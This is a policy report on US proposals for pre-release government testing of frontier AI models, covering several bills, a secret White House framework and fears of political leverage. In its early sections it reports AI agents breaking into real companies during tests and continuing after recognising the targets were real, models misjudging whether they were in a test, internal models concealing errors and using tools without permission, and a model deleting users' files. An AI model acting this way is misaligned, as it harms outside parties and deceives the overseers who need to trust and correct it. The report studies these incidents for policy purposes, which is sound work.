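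Since the July incidents, the companies have taken more control over how outsiders test their models. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, confirm that each challenge can be solved, specify what is forbidden and monitor the agents live. As worded, the request covers AISI and CAISI as well as private firms. The conditions are sensible, and AISI has adopted similar ones for itself, but they let a company set some of the terms on which the state may examine its product. Testing without internet access is also less realistic, because real attackers have it.

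### Models that may know they are in a test

Testing how a model will behave is harder than testing what it can do, because the result is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way outside the test. The summer's incidents show how easily a model can be wrong about whether it is being tested. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar gave the year as 2026.

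Opus 4.7 did worse. It eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it never stopped the attack. The research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic thought this might mean newer models behave better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

AISI does not know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A model may misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, which exaggerates the danger, or behave well because it suspects it is being watched, which gives false reassurance. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies models that deceive people. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, were getting worse.

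Although a model could fail on purpose to hide an ability, tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a success shows that the model has the ability whether it treats its surroundings as real or as a test. Officials therefore have good reason to concentrate on what models can do and to draw only modest conclusions from good behaviour.

Simulations may improve tests of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Testers could use such simulations to look for some of the same warning signs without putting strangers at risk. But officials would learn more if they also knew about faults in a model's training,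 which a test of the finished model doesn't reveal directly.

### Harm before release and afterwards

People who want more oversight object instead that pre-release testing comes too late. A company can use a model internally for months before it has a version to submit for testing. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) warned about the risks of companies using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards. AISI also concluded that harm can come from agents in research settings as well as from criminals who misuse public models.

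Several other incidents fit this description. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) reports that in March an agent inside Meta gave bad advice and acted without approval, exposing sensitive company and user data to employees for about two hours. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The activity went back to mid-May.

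On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) reports that these involved internal models concealing errors, making up information, using tools without permission or trying to get round restrictions. OpenAI said the industry had not solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

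Other harm appears only when customers start using a model. By 12 July, three days after the general release of GPT-5.6, there were reports that Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). CAISI had just done extra tests on the same model. Those tests may still have been good, since CAISI looks for threats to national security, not careless handling of files. OpenAI had itself warned of the risk, so finding a fault before release does not always prevent the damage.

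| Incident | When it happened | Could a government test before release have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's internal tests | Unlikely, because the main model was never meant for release |
| Attacks from Irregular's environment | Private tests for three companies | Perhaps the models' recklessness, but not the open connection |
| AISI's incident | Government test of models already in use | Yes, if AISI had run a similar but contained test earlier |
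| Posts on the German wiki | OpenAI's internal work | Unlikely, because the posts began long before any release |
| Exposure of data at Meta | Internal use | No, unless Meta had planned to release the same agent |
| Deleted files and databases | Use by customers | Yes, if the testers had included everyday tasks |

AISI's study is the best evidence for testing earlier. AISI had helped to test the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, but those tests covered misuse by people, not what an agent might do on its own. If AISI had run the July challenge in May, with proper containment, Anthropic could have warned its partners before they received Mythos 5. However, AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, so it might not have thought to run the test then.

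For the incidents inside companies, a duty to report would have been more useful than a test. OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks but didn't tell the public because it considered the episode similar to others it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company acknowledged that developers lack a clear standard for reporting such cases and promised to write one. President Biden's reporting duty had covered models still in training, but Trump ended it before these agents existed. Members of Congress soon cited the incidents in support of new bills, as in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

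METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' wishes, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's president told a Senate hearing on 30 September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but the company had agreed to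 this.

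## July to November 2026: bills in Congress to make testing compulsory

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a frontier model after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) would make the largest developers hire private verifiers and let the Commerce Department suspend a frontier model in an emergency. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced ten months earlier, would require government staff to test models before release, but neither House bill would.

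| | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies earning at least $500m a year from a hosted model that took over $100m of computing power to develop | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | Nobody | Private auditors and verifiers, for the bigger companies |
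| Can the government block release? | Yes, if the developer won't take part, but not because of a bad result | No, but it can order a shutdown after an incident | Only by emergency order |
| Penalties | At least $1m a day | Up to $2m a day, or $20m for defying an order | Mostly up to $1m a day; for defying an order, up to $10m a day and ten years in prison |
| State laws | No provision | Overrides open-records laws only | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
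| Last recorded stage | In a Senate committee, June 2026 | No floor vote by early October 2026 | In House committees, early September 2026 |

The bills have moved slowly. Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee in September 2025. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the act in September and add rules on containing models during tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending early that month. The Kill Switch Act gained supporters from both parties, but PolicyRisk (2026) recorded no vote on it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that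 has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### A government test with no pass mark

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would run classified tests on any AI system above the computing threshold that President Biden had used in his reporting requirement for developers. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department needed, which could include source code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release the system.

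The bill would make testing compulsory without giving the department a veto over release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated could then release the model whatever the report concluded. The bill contains no safety criteria, although Nextgov reported in 2025 that developers would have to meet such criteria before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was closer in describing a duty to submit models for testing.

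The bill could still delay a release, because it does not define participation or give the department a deadline. Suppose the developer of Heron hands over everything on 8 February and wants to launch on 1 March. The developer could argue that it has done its duty, and the department could reply that participation lasts until the tests end. The minimum fine of $1 million might not make a large developer wait. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. That is about $178 million a day, so Anthropic could easily afford the minimum. But the bill sets no maximum, and a smaller company might not risk launching before the tests end.

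It also has no exemption for small companies. A start-up that substantially modified a large open-weight model for commercial use would count as a developer, with the same duties as the company that trained it. A government store of every leading model's weights would be a much better target for spies than the list of training runs that worried Republicans in 2024.

The tests would cover more than hacking and weapons. They would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. A tester can ask a model to break into a simulated network, but no laboratory test can show whether it will put accountants out of work, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it. The argument for regulating uses instead of the technology is strongest for harms of this kind.

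*Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog about chemical security rules, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That growth is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law before the department could license models, and would have to approve even a new definition of the systems covered. But the bill would require the department to send Congress recommendations on permanent oversight, including licensing, within 360 days. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

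### Emergency powers after release

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not affect when companies release models. The Department of Homeland Security would require large companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. After an incident, the department could order a company to do any of these things, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to court.

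Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, from Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who compared it to a braking system and expected companies with good brakes to win more customers. Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. In August, Lieu said Congress had to pass the bill that year because closed models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

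The bill probably would not have applied to those hacks. The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which is defined to exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by then all happened during tests. The government could argue that a test stops being a test once the model enters a stranger's server, but the text is unclear on this point. Another reason for doubt is that the bill covers companies that offer a model to outsiders, while the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the gap.

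The complaint about delay does not apply to the bill, but the state would still influence how companies design their systems, and an order would come after customers had begun to rely on the model. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable in June, all its users lost access. The drafters tried to limit such damage by asking the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

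### Private verifiers and a limited emergency power

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act from a much broader draft they had published on 4 June. That draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

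The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increases a developer's duties with its size:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, including any assessment of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
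- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It might do so by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

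Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended these tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The tiers address the worry about start-ups better than the Senate bill does. But a company that spent $20 billion of investors' money and had almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them to keep up with more efficient training.

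The commerce secretary, not the auditor or the verifier, could block a release. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings.

These rules would have given Anthropic some protection in June. Commerce would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the ban and, unless the danger was too urgent, give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before imposing the ban. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the government had to justify its order. But the hearing could take 30 days, while the June ban lasted 19, and courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Anthropic's quickest remedy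 under the bill would have been to ask the secretary to lift the order, since the secretary would have had to answer within 14 days.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could end the practice of restricting models through unrelated laws, but only if a court accepted that catastrophic risk was the real reason for a restriction. In June, Commerce cited military-intelligence uses and emerging technology, and it could cite them again. The clause would do even less about private requests like the one to OpenAI, which had no legal force.

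In exchange, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. This restriction is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no three-year limit. State attorneys general who opted in could sue companies that broke the bill's reporting and verification rules, but California could not add stricter rules if those proved too weak.

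### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

Requiring a company to publish test results interferes with it least, because no outsider needs to examine the model and the company keeps its release date. The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further, because officials would set minimum requirements for companies' risk plans and review them every year. A future administration could use those requirements to influence how companies build models, though it would have to propose them publicly first.

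Disclosure also depends on companies having something useful to disclose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar framework that OpenAI had proposed and found that its most important parts, including severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. Moving the work from government testers to companies or auditors doesn't solve this problem, because they all lack reliable methods, as the unstable scores in the first joint tests showed for government.

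Incident reporting leaves design and release decisions to the company, so the objection to state intervention mostly does not apply to it. Moran introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours.

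A 72-hour reporting limit would hardly have sped up disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI made public about a day after it realised its agents were responsible. The earlier warning signs matter more, because one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and a report then could have alerted officials about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But the FRONTIER Act requires a report on "loss of control" without defining the term, so OpenAI might have decided that the episode didn't qualify. A report about a released model may also arrive only after the model has hurt someone.

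Private verification is more of a state intervention than it looks. The Commerce Department would decide who may be a verifier, approve its methods and revoke its licence if it missed inadequate safeguards in models it had checked. The risk of losing its business gives a verifier reason to demand more caution than the law requires, but it also has reason to demand less, because the developer chooses and hires it. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, but it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

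The standard that verifiers must apply is as much a political judgement as a technical one. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the model Heron provides $500 million in benefits a year to its users, and a verifier estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that it contributes to a $100 billion attack. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so Heron passes. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 billion and Heron should fail. No current test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities. In ordinary cases, private verifiers would make this decision instead of officials, but they would still be making it on the public's behalf.

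### An industry regulator

A proposal outside the three bills would have the industry run the tests itself. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokers that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas proposed the idea in April, Google took it up in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did so in July.

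Hassabis wanted AI companies to pay for a federally overseen body whose board of independent experts would review models. The body would work with government laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted people from the open-source community on the board. In Google's version, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* relayed a report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

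Such a body could pay higher salaries than CAISI can, and change its tests without waiting for a federal rule. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended the idea mainly by arguing that AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published an article attacking such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

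On a podcast on 21 August, David Sacks called the idea a "Trojan horse" and predicted that voluntary standards and testing before release would become law. He argued that regulators could then apply the same standards to open and closed models, and that open models might be "shut off" because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)). Days earlier, he had warned that developers would have to wait for approval of their models from "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, while China's developers carried on.

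FINRA's history supports the prediction about compulsion. The Cato Institute (2026) pointed out that most brokers cannot practically do business outside FINRA, so expulsion can mean exclusion from the industry. An AI equivalent might decide whether a company could sell its product. Supporters were open about this. Thomas's April proposal, published in Lawfare, called for binding rules that the government could approve or change. The SEC can also veto FINRA's rules, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted, so the state would keep much of the control. An industry regulator with compulsory membership would therefore move the intervention to a private body and make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible.

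Sacks also accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that the company tried to design proposals that slowed down frontier developers and helped smaller rivals, often through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. He favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Kahn, who reported the exchange, added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Neither reply fully answers Sacks on open models. Amodei's exemptions would spare small developers but wouldn't help a large one that wants to publish its weights. Kahn's example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants don't have to be able to recall every meal, a kind of requirement that developers of open models couldn't meet.

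### Why open-weight models are a hard case

Because no order can recall the copies of an open-weight model, a test before publication is the last chance to prevent harm. This test is also harder to do well than a test of a closed model. If testers find a jailbreak in a hosted model after launch, the company can add a new classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable. The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

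Users can also remove an open model's refusals by training it further, so testing how well those refusals work reveals little about what a determined attacker could do. Testers have to measure the model's underlying abilities and guess how much others will add with new tools and training. A tester who assumed the worst would recommend against publishing almost any capable model, while one who looked only at the model as submitted could approve something that becomes dangerous a week later.

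A common standard for open and closed models would lead to the ban on open models that Sacks fears if it required monitoring or an off switch. Separate standards could avoid this, but if the standard for open models were much weaker, a company could escape the stricter one by publishing its model's weights.

The bills differ in how they treat open releases. The Senate bill treats an open release like any other, so the developer must submit the model for testing but may then publish it even if the results are alarming. The Kill Switch Act covers models that companies host for customers, so it does not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment. Its emergency orders extend to modified copies and to later models trained on the original's answers, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates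 and people knowingly working with them. An independent hobbyist who had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it.

Compulsory testing also raises the question of what to compare a new model with. Anthropic defended Fable by showing that other models, including a Chinese one, gave the same help. The FRONTIER Act supports this kind of argument only in part. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the developer. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Without that limit, developers could use each open release to justify the next, but the limit might also force American developers to withhold abilities that anyone can already download from abroad.

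Compulsory testing would be hardest to enforce against developers outside the United States. The Senate bill's ban on untested releases would apply to a foreign company that offered its model to Americans, but a company with no American staff or assets could ignore the fine. Officials could still test its model as soon as the weights were public, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3, and warn the hospitals and banks that might be attacked.

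## August to November 2026: an unpublished framework and the fear of political control

Officials finished the voluntary framework for early access to AI models by 1 August 2026, the deadline under Executive Order 14409, but the White House has refused to publish it. Participating companies know the rules, but the public and most other developers do not. The secrecy strengthened an older objection to government testing, which is that an official who can delay a release can ask for something in return for not delaying it, such as a change in what the model says or early access for an ally.

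### What outsiders know about the framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the text on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing an index the government produced in a lawsuit, describes the framework as a seven-page Word file dated 31 July.

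Outsiders have to infer most of the framework's contents from the June order. A model is covered if its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold on a classified test. For now the framework seems to apply only to closed models, and Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it that way. But officials and companies discussed open models at the August meeting, and the following day the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration might extend the framework to them.

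The June order gives officials up to 30 days with a covered model. It left open how quickly officials must decide whether a model is covered and how long trusted partners may have it before the public does. The framework may settle both points, but a company outside the process cannot find out.

Only participating companies may see the rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so even the engineers who build a covered model may not know the details of how it is tested.

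In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI because companies have been asked to show models to American testers before British ones.

The order does not penalize companies that decline to take part. However, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warned that refusal could damage a company's reputation and attract national security scrutiny, which might make the scheme close to compulsory in practice. After the Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's models in June, a developer would be unwise to assume that refusing would have no consequences.

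### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) called the administration's actions "a breathtaking intervention in the development of frontier AI models" and objected that officials had cited no statute for the framework. The group wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models, but did not ask for the classified test or its threshold.

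The White House science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little beyond the names of two officials involved. CBS News had reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

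Even so, the index of those records lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. Officials were therefore vetting customers before the framework existed and after they had finished it. The index does not show how many customers they turned down or why.

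The government cited a draft of the executive order dated 24 May to show its legal authority, but it also withheld that draft. It may not need much authority, since officials can ask a company for a favour without a statute, although they would need one to punish the company for refusing.

The government's account of the framework's secrecy has changed. In August the White House official treated it as unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government relied partly on an exemption for classified national security information, and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified the document since August, or it may contain some classified passages. The government also said it could not separate out any part for release, though seven pages of rules would normally include something harmless enough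 to publish. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

In June officials also told CAISI, the government's own testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI's director had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

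On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI.

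In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, published by ABC News, critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This fear is the opposite of the usual complaint about testing, because in this case political control would help a company release a dangerous model. Others thought working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

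The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISI. It replied that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. The Washington Examiner reported that Trump had announced the force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is unclear whether the force will take part in testing models. In September Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

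CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so it never had the independence of a court. The change in who it reports to therefore matters less than the end of published reports. When the American and British institutes published their first joint tests in 2024, anyone could see that a model's score had changed between rounds. If CAISI's superiors now changed a finding, outsiders would have no report to compare it with.

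### How an official could use a delay

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, expects to earn $5 million a day from it. On a call, an official mentions that the review is going slowly and complains that Heron is too critical of the president's tariffs. Another week's delay would cost the company $35 million, while adjusting Heron's answers might take a few engineers several days. The official has made no threat and the company has broken no rule, but the company has an obvious reason to make the change. Nobody outside would know, because there is no published deadline to show that the review was late.

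Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this argument in May, before Trump signed the order. Loesel (2026) reasoned in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that officials can extract concessions from a company if only the government stands between it and its revenue. Early concessions, such as proof that a model won't help users build a cyber weapon, may serve the public. Officials in a later administration could ask for proof that the model avoids opinions they consider harmful, or require the company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

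Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described similar worries that month, including that officials might block a model whose answers they considered "woke" or allow a release in exchange for an unrelated favour. The White House has used part of this argument. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying that this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

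Control over early access can also be valuable. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagined officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. He also imagined a president holding back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. Under the present arrangement, the rejected committee or company might never learn that a decision had been made.

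### The comparison with China

China is Loesel's main example of where this could lead. By his account, the government began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms with the state. In 2023 it extended the system to generative AI, requiring companies to complete a security assessment and register their service before offering a chatbot to the public. Registration looked like a light administrative duty at first, but regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". This turned the registry into a licensing system that let the government veto both a product and the content it could produce.

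A government can turn registration into a licence, while still calling it registration, by not answering until it gets what it wants. OpenAI's wait for a "green light" before the general release of GPT-5.6 was a milder case of this.

The comparison with China is weaker as a prediction about American politics. China's government already censored the internet, so its interest in what chatbots say did not come from a testing scheme. Its requirement is also compulsory, whereas an American developer can legally refuse, and can sue or complain to the press if officials threaten it. The FDA has been able to refuse new drugs since 1938 without gaining control over drug companies' opinions, which counts against Loesel's view that a checkpoint would "inevitably" become a tool of political power. The parallel is limited because drugs, unlike chatbots, do not express opinions. A company the FDA turns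 down can also point to a statute and a standard of evidence. American safeguards work much less well when nobody outside can see the rules or the decisions.

Loesel supported voluntary testing. He wanted CAISI to continue its evaluations, with companies lending it their most capable new models a few weeks before release. The June order followed much of that plan but still left companies worried about refusing. Voluntary testing is therefore not enough to remove the leverage he feared, because officials can get it from other laws, as Commerce did with export controls.

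### What officials have done and what critics fear

Critics often discuss actual decisions and imagined abuses together. The evidence for them differs greatly:

| Conduct | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delaying a release | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group for 13 days at the government's request |
| Vetting early customers | The government's index lists 28 messages to AI companies about cleared partners |
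| Punishing a company that defied the government | One judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, but no court ruled on the June ban |
| Trying to influence models' political content | Trump issued an order against "woke AI", which concerned models that federal agencies buy |
| Demanding different political answers in return for a release | None |
| Giving political allies early access | None, but the partners' names are secret |
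| Delaying a model to help a competitor | None |

The administration has shown that it can delay a model's release and that it cares about models' politics, but nobody has shown that it delayed a model because of its politics. Officials had a security reason to act in June, even if the evidence for it was weak.

The lack of evidence for the worst abuses is only slightly reassuring, because a company that gave in to a political demand would have little reason to publicise it. Doing so would embarrass the company and anger the people reviewing its next model. But secrecy does not prove corruption either. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, made a more careful claim when she told Marcus that secret rules are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and also for mistakes that openness could prevent.

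The dispute with the Pentagon is the best reason to take the fear of political control seriously. It began because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for certain purposes, not because of a danger found in testing. Officials in the same administration later decided when Anthropic could sell its best models. They may have acted in good faith, but Anthropic could not check this without a published standard.

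### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself, because a leak would help enemies, as well as developers who wanted to manipulate the results. The exact threshold is also sensitive, because a developer could aim to stay just below it.

There are also reasons to keep the names of trusted partners secret. The government withheld them as confidential business information, and a company would not want competitors to have its customer list. Publishing the names would also show thieves who wanted a powerful unreleased model which banks or electricity suppliers already had it. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, and how many they had accepted and refused, without naming any of them.

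None of these reasons justifies keeping the procedure secret. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing how many days officials have to answer a developer or which office hears complaints. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had opposed Biden's reporting duty, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, also criticised the decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed his own request for the text.

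The administration's defenders also argued that the framework was still changing, but that is a reason to publish it as a draft. Commerce published its reporting rule as a proposal in September 2024, and critics used the opportunity to attack its cost and legal basis.

### Rules that would limit the leverage

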